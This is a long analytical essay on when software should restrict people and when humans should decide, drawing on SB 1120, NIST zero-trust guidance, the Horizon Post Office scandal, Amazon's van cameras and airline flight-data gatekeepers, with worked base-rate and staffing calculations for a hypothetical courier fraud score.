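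The remaining consideration is whether the case depends on a fact or on intent and excuse. Software can check whether a laptop has the latest security update. Whether a courier's detour was dishonest depends on why the courier took it, and the excuse is often something no designer thought to list, such as a closed bridge or a customer who asked to meet at a different door.

Green uses a similar distinction to sort government decisions by two criteria. The first is how much discretion the decision needs, meaning judgement about the individual case. The second is how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous testing for the task, openness to inspection and the stakes. Where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would rely mainly or entirely on the algorithm. Where the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he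 would not use it. In the mixed cases he would have people decide, using the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

The grid adds a useful condition, because no arrangement can make up for a bad score. But it leaves out urgency, so an organisation can't use it to choose between blocking someone provisionally and waiting for a reviewer. The table below assumes a well-tested score and applies the four grounds to four restrictions.

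| Restriction | Severity | Can it be undone? | Harm done by waiting | Fact or intent? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request from a work laptop that lacks a security update | Low: one file or program | Yes, by updating the laptop | High: an attacker could get in | Fact | The machine restricts |
| Stopping a bank transfer that looks like theft | Medium, or high if a bill is due | Usually, if the bank acts quickly | High: the money could be gone in minutes | Fact: is this the customer? | The machine asks for more proof, and restricts provisionally if none arrives |
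| Suspending the courier over a detour | High: the income stops | The account can be restored, but the lost evening needs compensation | Low: the platform can hold back the disputed pay | Intent and excuse | The machine recommends and a human decides first |
| Ending a benefit because of suspected fraud | Very high: food and rent | Often not | Usually low: the agency can reclaim money later | Intent and excuse | A human decides without the score |

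These judgements would change with different facts. If the platform suspected the courier of assaulting a customer, waiting for a person to decide could be dangerous, and a provisional automatic suspension would make sense where the law allows it. Under the Platform Work Directive, the platform would instead need a person on duty who could decide within minutes. A cautious platform under that directive would also have a person decide whether to hold back the disputed pay.

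In the benefit case, the score may do harm even as one more piece of information for the official. A finding of fraud needs evidence of what the claimant knew and did. If the score draws on that evidence, the official can look at the evidence directly. If the score draws on how similar people behaved, it provides no information about this claimant's intentions but may still sway the official.

### Letting machines grant but not refuse

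Another approach lets software grant a request but allows only a person to refuse it. California has such a rule for health insurance. Insurers there use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, and The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare and other large insurers faced class actions over their use of AI to deny claims. State senator Josh Becker responded with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. According to the California State Senate's page on the bill, wrongful denials can cause serious harm to health and even death.

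Under the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may determine necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Any of the insurer's reviewers may approve a request, but only a clinician may refuse or change it.

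The law never expressly allows software to approve requests. Read alone, its sentence about who determines medical necessity would cover approvals too, but it refers back to a rule about refusals and changes, so the natural reading is that software may approve requests. The rule also covers only medical necessity, so it doesn't apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the policy excludes the treatment.

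The word "delay" matters most for the choice among the five arrangements, because it rules out a provisional refusal, in which the software holds up a treatment until a doctor reviews it. Once the insurer has the information it needs, it generally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. If it misses the deadline, it has to explain the delay in writing, and the state regulator may impose a penalty for each failure. The treatment is not approved automatically, whereas an account would be restored when a provisional restriction ended. The law gives more protection to care already under way, which the insurer may not cut off until the treating provider has agreed to a new care plan.

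A one-sided rule makes sense when a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful grant. It also saves work, since clinicians don't have to review the easy approvals. For the courier, the equivalent rule would let software lift a block but not impose one. The app could clear the flag when the courier detoured around a road on the city's list of closures.

The rule doesn't work where people compete for a limited number of places. If software picks 10 of 200 job applicants for interview, it has in effect refused the other 190. Even in health insurance, reviewers see only the requests that the software did not approve, and they may come to treat the lack of approval as advice to refuse.

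Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, raises a more general objection in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), where he considers a system in which people can have a human review only the decisions that go against them. He uses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check, which a conscientious official later discovered. But he argues that applicants whom the system rightly refused would also appeal, and some of them would win. He expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised.

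SB 1120 avoids the part of this objection about who appeals, because a clinician has to examine every refusal based on medical necessity, whether or not the patient complains. It does not avoid the harm that wrong grants cause. Huq points out that reversing a correct decision also does harm, for example when someone a court should have kept in custody commits a violent crime. An organisation should therefore adopt a one-sided rule only after it has examined what harm its wrong grants cause and who suffers it.

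### Why computer security automates

In computer security, wrongly granting access is often more dangerous than wrongly denying it, because it can let an attacker in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide *Zero Trust Architecture* describes a network in which no user or device is trusted merely for being inside it. When someone wants to open a file, they send a request, and software called the policy engine grants or denies it. The engine can also revoke access later. A second program, the policy administrator, carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection.

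The engine decides by means of a "trust algorithm", which draws on several kinds of information:

- the request itself, including the device's operating system and whether it has the latest updates;
- the user's identity and privileges, the time and place, and sometimes the user's past behaviour;
- the known condition of the device;
- the requirements of the file or program, such as a ban on access from foreign internet addresses;
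- reports of current attacks and malicious software.

In the version that uses scores, the algorithm weights these inputs and calculates a confidence score. If the score is above the threshold for the file, the user can open it. If the score is too low, the engine denies the request or reduces the user's privileges, for example by letting them read the file but not change it. The administrator can also pause a session until the user proves their identity again.

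The number of decisions is one reason to automate. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* specifies that the engine evaluates each request for a resource. If 1,000 employees each made 50 requests a day and a person spent a minute on each, the company would need more than 800 hours of review a day, or over 100 full-time reviewers. Another reason is that, as NIST notes, a score that takes recent behaviour into account adapts faster than rules administrators have to edit by hand.

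The four grounds also favour automation here. Refusing one request does little harm, and the user can often fix the problem, while an attacker can copy a lot of files during a half-hour review. Most of the questions are factual, but they become less so when the software judges behaviour. In one of NIST's examples, a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day opens more than 100. This could be an attacker, a dishonest employee or someone preparing an audit. In the example, the algorithm may send an alert, which lets a person investigate.

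NIST expects wrongful denials when an organisation first installs such a system, and describes a "tuning" phase in which administrators adjust the criteria or weights. How long this phase lasts depends partly on how many wrong decisions the organisation will tolerate. Tuning is a reasonable way to improve the software, but it doesn't help an employee who is locked out in the meantime.

If the software refuses one file, the employee can do something else. If it shuts them out of everything, they can't work, and the lockout has become a suspension. The employer should then treat it as one:

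- The employee needs a way to reach a person who can restore access, and it must not require the locked account.
- A full lockout should be provisional, and if it lapses, the employee should get back at least limited access after proving their identity in another way.
- The employer should go on paying the employee, since the purpose of the lockout is to protect the network.
- A low trust score should not count as evidence of misconduct. If the employer wants to discipline the employee, a person has to investigate what happened.

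The security argument only partly applies to a delivery platform. NIST's principles are for work inside an organisation or with its partners, not for services to the general public, though NIST says some of them may suit registered customers and others with a special relationship to the organisation. A courier might fall into that group, but the trust algorithm could at most justify an automatic check on who is using the courier's account, not letting software decide whether the courier cheated. The guidance also lacks the force of law, and NIST's practice guide expressly disclaims any statutory authority.

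### Is there a right to a human decision?

The reasoning so far treats human decisions as useful in some places and wasteful in others. Huq considers whether people are owed one regardless, as many believe, and finds no general justification for that claim when governments hand out benefits or use coercion.

Like the ICO, Huq takes the right to mean human judgement after the machine has classified a person, not the human work of designing the software. He doubts that such review would make decisions more accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions worse when they overrode risk scores. Huq calls extra review that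 increases the number of errors "undue process".

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes a proposal to replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would also cover due process, privacy and equality. It presents the proposal as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

The best reply is that most of this evidence is about predictions. A probation officer can't look up whether someone will reoffend next year, but a reviewer can correct a machine by looking up whether a bridge was closed last Friday. Human review also removed most of the flags in the air passenger system that the CJEU examined, though that is an improvement only if the reviewers were right. Even if software is perfectly calibrated, 17 of every 100 couriers it gives an 83% chance of having cheated are honest. Huq would answer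 that the total number of errors matters more than any one case, which is fair, but a quick check of the road closures could reduce the total too.

He is also closer to his opponents than his conclusion suggests, because he would not use machines where no measurable quantity tracks what is being judged, or where the decision requires moral judgement. Whether the courier has a good excuse is at least partly a moral question.

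Green criticises human review on different grounds. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research shows people are bad at all three forms of oversight (a later section examines the experiments), and that promising human oversight therefore makes poor systems look safe.

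The promise also shifts blame to people with less control over the system. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had far more control over its use than the detective did.

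Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that the people who oversee it can do so effectively. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A delivery platform could write the same kind of justification and show it to a regulator or the couriers' representatives.

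Approval in advance and human review do different jobs, and Green doesn't propose to abolish reviewers. Approval in advance can't foresee every event that will make a score wrong, such as a closed bridge. A committee might spend months on the fraud score and still leave the courier blocked on Friday evening, with nobody to call. If an organisation needs its reviewers to overturn a large share of the flags, it should repair the score or stop using it. Once the score is good, reviewers are there for the cases it can't get right.

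Others base the right to a human decision on dignity. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle, and perhaps never will. They also accept that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument favours having a person decide from the start over adding a reviewer at the end. Huq replies that there may be little dignity in having a powerful stranger judge your failings in a few minutes, and that some people would prefer an impersonal machine. This is a good argument against forcing a human decision on everyone, but a weaker one against a right that people can choose not to use.

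The courier has a stronger claim to be heard, because the courier knows something that the platform doesn't. Ji (2026) adds in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that the person affected needs room to understand and question the decision, as well as a professional who judges well. Huq worries that reviewers will struggle to tell true stories from false ones. How serious that is depends on the story, since a reviewer can check a road closure but can't easily check whether a customer asked to meet at another door.

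Accountability is the remaining argument, and Green's evidence weakens it more than the others. A named human decision-maker gives the blocked person someone to hold responsible, and SB 1120 requires insurers to give treating providers the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. But naming someone can also protect the people who bought the system. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention the risk of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an opaque system takes the blame for its failures. An organisation can reduce that risk by recording, for every restriction, the names of the reviewer who decided the case and the manager who approved the score and its threshold.

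## Keeping the incident record apart from the judgement

Knowing who decided a case helps little if nobody can tell what that person knew from what they assumed. Sterling describes how Uber suspended drivers on suspicion of taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares. That suspicion combined the distance driven, a comparison with a shorter route, and an accusation that the driver meant to inflate the fare.

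Suppose a taxi app records an 11.2 km trip when a 7.9 km route was possible, and the driver's account gets a high fraud score. The case has four layers, and each can be wrong in a different way.

| Layer | Example | How it can be wrong | Who writes it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 11.2 km driven, 7.9 km possible | Poor satellite signal, wrong clock, outdated map | The phone and the mapping software | Technical staff add a correction beside the original, which nobody changes |
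| Event label | "Detour" | The rule uses the wrong comparison or too low a limit | Software, under a written rule | A reviewer for one trip, the rule's owner for all trips |
| Inference | "Inflated the fare" | The driver had a good reason, or nothing to gain | A reviewer only | Another reviewer, on appeal |
| Score | 83 | It inherits the errors above and may weigh them badly | The scoring software | The software recalculates it after a correction, and nobody edits it by hand |

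Even the two distances in the reading differ in quality. The app gets 11.2 km by adding up the distances between recorded positions, so it may add distance the car never covered if those positions jump about while the car waits at a red light. The 7.9 km is the map distance for a route that nobody drove.

The label should describe the comparison without implying a reason for it. "Detour" suggests that the driver chose to go the long way round. "Route 42% longer than the shortest on the map" is clumsier, but a reviewer can check it, and it doesn't imply that anyone is at fault.

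The inference is the layer most likely to be missing from the file, because software usually goes straight from the label to the score. The accusation then appears only in the name "fraud score". Having to write "the driver inflated the fare" raises obvious questions, such as whether the app quoted a fixed fare before the trip. If it did, the driver gained nothing by driving another 3.3 km.

Corrections to an incident label must also change the score. If a reviewer lifts the courier's block but leaves the label in place, the score stays at 83. If the reviewer withdraws the label, the software should recalculate the score, which should return to the 71 it was before the delivery. But judgements about the courier should not affect how incidents are labelled. If a platform counts earlier flags as evidence of dishonesty, one wrong flag makes another more likely.

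Small errors at each layer can add up to a large one. Suppose that 98% of distance readings are right, 90% of the labels based on them pick out a real detour, and 60% of real detours are dishonest. All three conditions are then met in 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60 of cases, or about 53%. About 47 of every 100 accusations would be unfounded, even though the platform could truthfully advertise 98% accurate distances.

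### A model record for the courier

The record below covers the courier's delivery on the evening the bridge was closed. All the entries are invented, including the error rates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reading | 4.4 km ridden; shortest route on the map 3.0 km |
| Source | The courier's phone for the ride; the city map of 1 March for the shortest route |
| Time | Ride from 18:42 to 19:01 on Friday; log received at 19:02 |
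| Label | "Route 47% longer than the shortest", applied by software to any route more than 25% longer |
| Known error rate | Distance: more than 5% out in 2 of 100 test rides. Label: 10 of 100 audited labels relied on a wrong map. Inference of fraud: never tested |
| Missing context | Not yet checked when the software made the record: road closures, customer's messages, other couriers' routes |
| Courier's account | "The bridge was closed, so I took the next one." Received at 19:20 |
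| Reviewer's finding | No inflated distance; label withdrawn |
| Reviewer's reasons | The city's list has the bridge closed from 17:00, and three other couriers took the same route. Signed at 19:45 |

The table has no row for the score because a reviewer who sees 83 beside the distance may take the distance as confirmation of the score, although the software calculated the score from the distance. The platform can keep the score in a separate file, along with the version of the software that produced it, so that an auditor can later compare the score with the finding.

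Each error rate applies to only one layer, and the entry for a layer that nobody has tested should be "never tested" rather than blank. Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, told the British government that prosecutors should treat the errors of probabilistic technology as important evidence in a defendant's favour. The same reasoning applies inside a platform, because a known rate of wrong labels is a reason to doubt any particular label.

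Software can fill in the missing-context field by default, since its designers know what information it can't access. The field also prevents a common confusion between "we looked and found no road closure" and "nobody looked".

The record should give the courier's account in the courier's own words, because an employee who shortens it to "courier claims road closed" has already cast doubt on it. The reviewer then writes a finding in a separate field, leaving the reading and the account unchanged. If the software flags the courier again next month, the next reviewer should see this finding as well as the earlier flag.

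For a small restriction, such as asking for a photograph, the reading, its source and the label are probably enough, because a full record takes time to complete. The platform needs the full record once someone's income depends on the case.

### Horizon: a calculation treated as a fact

The British Post Office did the opposite for years. It relies on sub-postmasters, mostly self-employed people who run local branches. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon logged each branch's sales, payments and cash deliveries and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, the difference appeared as a shortfall.

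A shortfall is calculated by subtracting the cash counted from the total recorded by the software. If £1,000 appears to be missing, either someone took it or the software's total is £1,000 too high. In a 2015 incident that the High Court later examined, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 cash delivery four times, making a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, appear to be £24,000 short.

The Post Office generally treated such differences as real losses and held sub-postmasters liable. It suspended many of them, often without pay, and brought private prosecutions. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that the Post Office also threatened people with prosecution to make them cover shortfalls that did not exist.

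Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six sub-postmasters and staff a year, according to Computer Weekly. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions of sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015, which is over 40 a year. A sevenfold rise that coincides with new software could mean that better accounts were exposing thieves whom paper ledgers had missed, or that the software was faulty. The Post Office could have tested the two explanations by tracing where the money went.

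Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that sub-postmasters could not see, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Those defendants had to contest an inference of theft without the evidence that the reading was wrong.

In December 2019 a group of sub-postmasters proved in the High Court that computer errors had caused shortfalls. Successful appeals followed, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that over 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in compensation by 30 September 2026. That is many times the number of people convicted, so most of those compensated never had a conviction. Far more people faced demands for repayment, suspension or the loss of their contracts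 than were prosecuted.

Horizon may not be the only faulty system. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office is contesting three appeals against convictions based on older software, and the government announced an independent investigation of that software in October 2026.

### The presumption that computers work

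The criminal courts once required more proof. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded a computer-produced document unless the side relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In the 1990s the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on removing this requirement. In its reply, quoted by Computer Weekly, the Post Office called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

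Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and since 2000 the courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the other side then has to prove that it worked.

A defendant can hardly show that without knowing about the fault. Paul Marshall, whom Solicitors Journal cites, traces the repeal to the false beliefs that computer users can usually see a computer's errors and that they usually caused them. In the Horizon cases, both beliefs counted against the sub-postmasters.

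It is less clear how much harm the presumption did by itself. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knew of no case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted it. Section 69 was also a weaker safeguard than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. A Post Office manager might have given a similar assurance about Horizon. The failure to disclose Horizon's bugs therefore probably mattered more than the presumption. A defendant who knew about the bugs could have rebutted the presumption. Even under section 69, a court that didn't know about them might have relied on one employee's word that the system was working.

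Between January and April 2025, the government asked for evidence on reform, but attempts to change the law in 2026 have achieved little so far. In February, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Chakrabarti's argument that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases. She withdrew the proposal and in March introduced a narrower one, which would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if it could not reasonably be challenged, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

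Lord Arbuthnot supported the March version by citing a minister's letter about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of the system, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said their criminal courts had not stopped functioning. Parallel Parliament also records that Chakrabarti withdrew this proposal, trusting the minister to pursue the matter through court rules.

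The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. These would stop short of abolishing the presumption, since the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes their purpose as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute. The committee's next set of rules, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June and mostly in force since 5 October, does not amend the part on hearsay, where the change would have gone, and the presumption remains.

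The March proposal would be a sensible rule for a platform's own reviews. A reviewer can accept a reading that nobody disputes, because proving that the phone worked on every delivery would waste effort. If the courier gives a specific reason to doubt a reading, the platform should have to show that the reading is reliable, and the reviewer should disregard it if the platform can't. The rule only works if the courier can see the log (a later section covers access to the record on appeal).

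The government wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including the output of fraud detection software, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as a photograph. This resembles the distinction between a reading and the layers above it. The distinction is blurred, because the government treats breathalyser readouts as captured evidence although a breathalyser calculates its result. The courier's 4.4 km is also calculated, which is why even the reading in the model record has an error rate.

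### Delivery vans with cameras

Amazon delivers many of its parcels through small contractors, whose vans have cameras. The system, Netradyne Driveri, films the road and the driver and measures the van's movements. According to *Eyes on Drivers*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, it looks for 16 unsafe behaviours, such as reading texts or ignoring a stop sign. When it detects one, it warns the driver and uploads a video to Amazon. Entrepreneur reports that these events count towards drivers' performance scores, which can cost drivers bonuses, extra pay and prizes, and reduce the contractor's income.

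In this system the video is the reading, and many of the documented disputes are about labels applied to it, such as "distracted driving". Fortune's *Amazon delivery driver breaks down AI surveillance in vans* (2023) reports a driver's account that the camera mistook a colleague's beard-scratching for phone use and recorded a violation, which was then disputed. Other drivers told Vice that they had been flagged for looking at a side mirror or for stopping ahead of a stop sign at a blind intersection.

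Some of their complaints concern the inference instead. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* repeats drivers' reports that the system penalised them when another car cut in front of them. The van may have been too close to the car ahead, so the measurement and even the label could be right, but it would be a mistake to blame the van's driver.

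Video should make such disputes easy to settle if someone watches it. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Jamie Gomez, a former driver in Texas, said that his employer had asked Amazon for the images behind disputed events and received no reply. Amazon says that people review appeals manually, according to Neowin's *Innocent Amazon delivery drivers losing pay over poor judgements*. Both statements could be true if Amazon reviews formal appeals but ignores informal requests. In the same article, a contractor described getting 600 or 700 events a week and called reviewing the videos "way too much labor". At two minutes per video, the reviews would take at least 20 hours a week.

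Amazon has told reporters that some of the coverage is misleading and that the contractors decide whether to reward safe driving. Carscoops reports Amazon's claim that after the cameras arrived, accidents fell by 48% and stop sign and signal violations by 77%. According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, nobody outside Amazon knows how it counted violations before the cameras, and drivers may have learned to stop in a way the camera accepts, even if it is less safe. The fall in accidents is harder to dismiss, because a collision leaves damage whether or not a camera is running. But a warning system can prevent crashes and still score individual drivers unfairly, so even a proven safety benefit would not settle the drivers' complaint.

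The published disputes are mostly testimony, some of it second-hand, and don't establish how often the camera is wrong. Even a low error rate could make a contractor lose a bonus. Carscoops reports that contractors needed fewer than five distraction events per 100 routes for a "fantastic" score and the bonuses that go with it. If the camera recorded one false event every 20 routes, a contractor whose drivers were never distracted would reach five and miss the bonus. The record should therefore include the rate of false events per route, and an event a driver disputes should not count until someone has watched the video.

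### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Airlines monitor their pilots at least as closely, but under very different rules. An airliner's systems record airspeed, altitude, acceleration, engine settings, control positions and many other measurements. The airline's software later searches the data from routine flights for events such as an unusually steep descent or a hard landing. The EU requires a flight data monitoring programme of this kind for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27 tonnes, and the programme must be non-punitive and protect the source of the data. In the United States these programmes are voluntary, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls them Flight Operational Quality Assurance.

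Most people who work with the data don't know who was flying. Under the FAA's guidance, a *gatekeeper*, normally a member of the pilots' association, can link an event to a crew. Suppose the data show a late, steep descent. The analysts can measure the descent but not explain it, so the gatekeeper asks the pilots, who may say that air traffic control kept them high. The gatekeeper passes on the explanation without the names. In effect, the airline collects the reading, the label and the pilots' account before anyone in management can form a view of the pilots.

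EU guidance asks airlines to put the arrangement in a document signed by management and representatives of the crew. It should set out:

- which positions have access to the data, and how long the airline keeps it;
- how someone may ask a crew for context without disclosing who they are;
- when advice or further training follows, which must be constructive and not a punishment;
- when the airline may lift confidentiality, because of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern.

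In the United States, FAA regulation 13.401 bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule binds only the FAA, so it doesn't prevent a court from ordering an airline to hand over data.

The separation holds partly because the airline rarely needs to know who was flying. If 40 crews descend too steeply towards the same runway, the airline has to change the procedure for that runway, because punishing those crews would leave the next one with the same problem. Pilots also have bargaining power, because their association supplies the gatekeeper and, in a voluntary programme, can withdraw its cooperation if management misuses the data. Airlines have a strong reason to keep that cooperation, since a crash would harm them far more than an unpunished mistake.

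Van cameras could work in much the same way. Their stated purpose is safety, and a gatekeeper chosen by the drivers could ask for context before an event reached anyone who sets pay. Amazon and its contractors would have to stop basing bonuses on unreviewed events, which they might resist.

Keeping the incident record apart from the judgement is harder in fraud control. A platform can correct its map without knowing which courier took a detour, but it has to identify an account to suspend it. The American exception covers deliberate acts, which include the dishonesty a fraud score is meant to detect. Couriers also seldom have an association strong enough to appoint a gatekeeper, and a platform that wrongly suspends a courier has much less to lose than an airline that misses a warning.

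The platform could still borrow the order of the steps. An analyst would first compare the courier's route, with the name removed, to the closures and the routes of other couriers nearby. If the long route remained unexplained, someone outside the fraud team would ask the courier about it. The reviewer with the right to suspend the account would learn whose it was only if the courier's answer did not explain the route. On the evening the bridge was closed, the comparison of routes would have ended the case without anyone needing to know the courier's name.

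## Setting the threshold and staffing the review

Even the best incident record takes time to read, and whoever sets the threshold largely determines how much time reviewers have. A lower threshold produces more flags, so the same reviewers have fewer minutes for each one and can't check it as carefully. It also brings in weaker cases, so a larger share of the flags are wrong.

### How many flags are right

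The share of flags that are right depends on three numbers:

- the *base rate*, b: the share of all the people scored who did what the system is looking for;
- the *detection rate*, d: the share of those people whom the system flags;
- the *wrong-flag rate*, w: the share of innocent people whom the system flags.

The share of flags that are right, p, is then

p = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)w)

The numerator is the share of everyone scored who are rightly flagged, and the denominator adds the share who are wrongly flagged. The wrong-flag rate can differ greatly from the share of flags that are wrong, which is 1 − p, though the two are easy to confuse.

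Suppose the platform scores 100,000 couriers a month and 500 of them cheat. At a threshold of 80, the software catches 80% of the cheats, which is 400 people, and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,500 honest couriers, which is 1,990 people. Only 16.7% of the 2,390 flags are correct, much as in the air passenger data. A salesperson could still truthfully say that the software classifies 97.9% of couriers correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would classify 99.5% correctly.

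Suppose the platform lowers the threshold to 70 to catch more fraud. The software then catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 6% of the honest couriers. It flags 475 cheats and 5,970 honest people, so only 7.4% of the 6,445 flags are correct. The courier from the closed bridge had a score of 71 before the detour, so the software would already have flagged them by then.

The change looks worse if one counts only the flags it adds. Of the 4,055 additional flags, 75 are on cheats, or one in every 54.

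These results depend heavily on the share of couriers who cheat, which the platform can only estimate. With the threshold at 80 and the same detection and wrong-flag rates, p would be 3.8% if 100 couriers cheated and 45% if 2,000 did. If a vendor tested the software on cases in which half the couriers had cheated, 97.6% of the flags would be right. A buyer should therefore ask how common fraud was in the test data before relying on such a figure.

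### Minutes per case

A reviewer who works 150 hours a month on cases and spends 15 minutes on each can decide 600 cases a month. The table shows the staffing needed at each of the two thresholds.

| | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged, out of 500 | 400 | 475 |
| Honest couriers flagged, out of 99,500 | 1,990 | 5,970 |
| Flags a month | 2,390 | 6,445 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16.7% | 7.4% |
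| Hours of review at 15 minutes each | 598 | 1,611 |
| Reviewers needed | 4 | 11 |
| Minutes per case with four reviewers | 15 | 5.6 |

A reviewer can probably open the route log, look up road closures, compare other couriers' routes and read the courier's account in 15 minutes. A reviewer who has only 5.6 minutes has to skip some of these steps, even if nobody imposes a work quota.

The four reviewers could instead spend 15 minutes on each case, deciding about 2,400 of the 6,445 cases and leaving the rest waiting. If they started with the highest scores, they would review almost the same people as before, and the lower threshold would only create a backlog. If they took cases in order of arrival, they would see only about 177 cheats, compared with 400 at the higher threshold, so a platform that lowers its threshold without adding staff may catch less fraud.

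With more staff, catching the extra 75 cheats takes about 13.5 hours of review each, compared with 1.5 hours each for the first 400. That might still be worthwhile if each cheat were emptying someone's bank account, but it is a lot of work to stop a courier from padding routes.

It makes more sense to start with review capacity than with the threshold. The platform can time some careful reviews, work out how many its staff can do in a month, and set the threshold so that it flags no more cases than that. If too much fraud then goes undetected, the platform needs more reviewers or a better score.

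Even four reviewers are too few for 2,390 flags. The work would take 598 of their 600 hours, which leaves almost no time to cover sick leave and the cases that take an hour.

Flags also come in bursts, which matters when a provisional restriction lapses after two hours. Suppose 60 flags arrive evenly between six and eight on a Friday evening. Reviewing them takes 15 hours of work, and the last restrictions lapse at ten, so all four reviewers have to be on duty from six to ten. At the lower threshold, a proportionally larger burst would contain about 162 flags and require 11 reviewers. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 720 hours in a 30-day month, the work of nearly five people.

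### When a provisional restriction pays

A platform that can't review a flag immediately has to choose between restricting the person in the meantime and leaving them alone. Let H be the harm that the restriction prevents if the flag is right, and C the harm it does to an innocent person if the flag is wrong. The restriction has a chance p of preventing H and a chance 1 − p of causing C, so on average it does more good than harm only if

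pH > (1 − p)C

Dividing both sides by pC shows that H must be more than (1 − p)/p times C. This ratio is the number of wrong flags for each right one. At the threshold of 80 it is 1,990 divided by 400, so H has to be about five times C. At the threshold of 70, H has to be nearly 13 times C. For the 4,055 flags added by lowering the threshold from 80 to 70, H has to be 53 times C.

H includes only the harm that would occur before a reviewer decides, because blocking an account now can't undo last month's fraud. Suppose a dishonest courier would take another €6 in the two hours before a decision, and an honest courier blocked for those two hours would lose €30. H is then €6, but it would have to be about €150 to justify the block, so holding back the disputed pay remains the better measure.

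A bank may reach the opposite conclusion with equally inaccurate flags. If a thief could take €5,000 while the real customer would lose only an hour's use of the account, a freeze is worth it even when five out of six flags are wrong.

The rule is equivalent to p > C ÷ (H + C), a form more useful for setting a second threshold. If H and C are equal, the chance that the flag is right has to be above one half. The 16.7% is an average over all flags, and a courier with a score of 99 is presumably more likely to have cheated than one with 81. The platform could group past cases by score and restrict provisionally only in the score bands where enough flags were right.

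C is the weak point of this calculation because the platform estimates it but the courier bears it, so the platform has a reason to choose a low number. Paying wrongly blocked couriers for the lost time would make the platform bear at least part of C. C also depends on the review that follows. If a hurried reviewer confirms a wrong block, the courier loses far more than two hours' income, and the platform has to include that risk in C.

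Some people will object to the rule itself because it lets the platform block five honest couriers to stop one cheat whenever that gives a better total. Those who think an innocent person should not be blocked because of other people's fraud can give C more weight, but there is no formula for how much. The question doesn't arise for courier suspensions covered by the Platform Work Directive.

### What a restriction hides

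To use either formula, the platform needs to know how often its flags are right, but restricting people prevents it from collecting some of the evidence. If a flagged courier is honest, further deliveries would count against the suspicion, but blocking the account ends those deliveries. A lender has the same difficulty with everyone it turns down, because it can't observe whether they would have repaid the loan.

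A reviewer can recover part of this evidence when the suspicion is about past conduct, but not when the score is a prediction.

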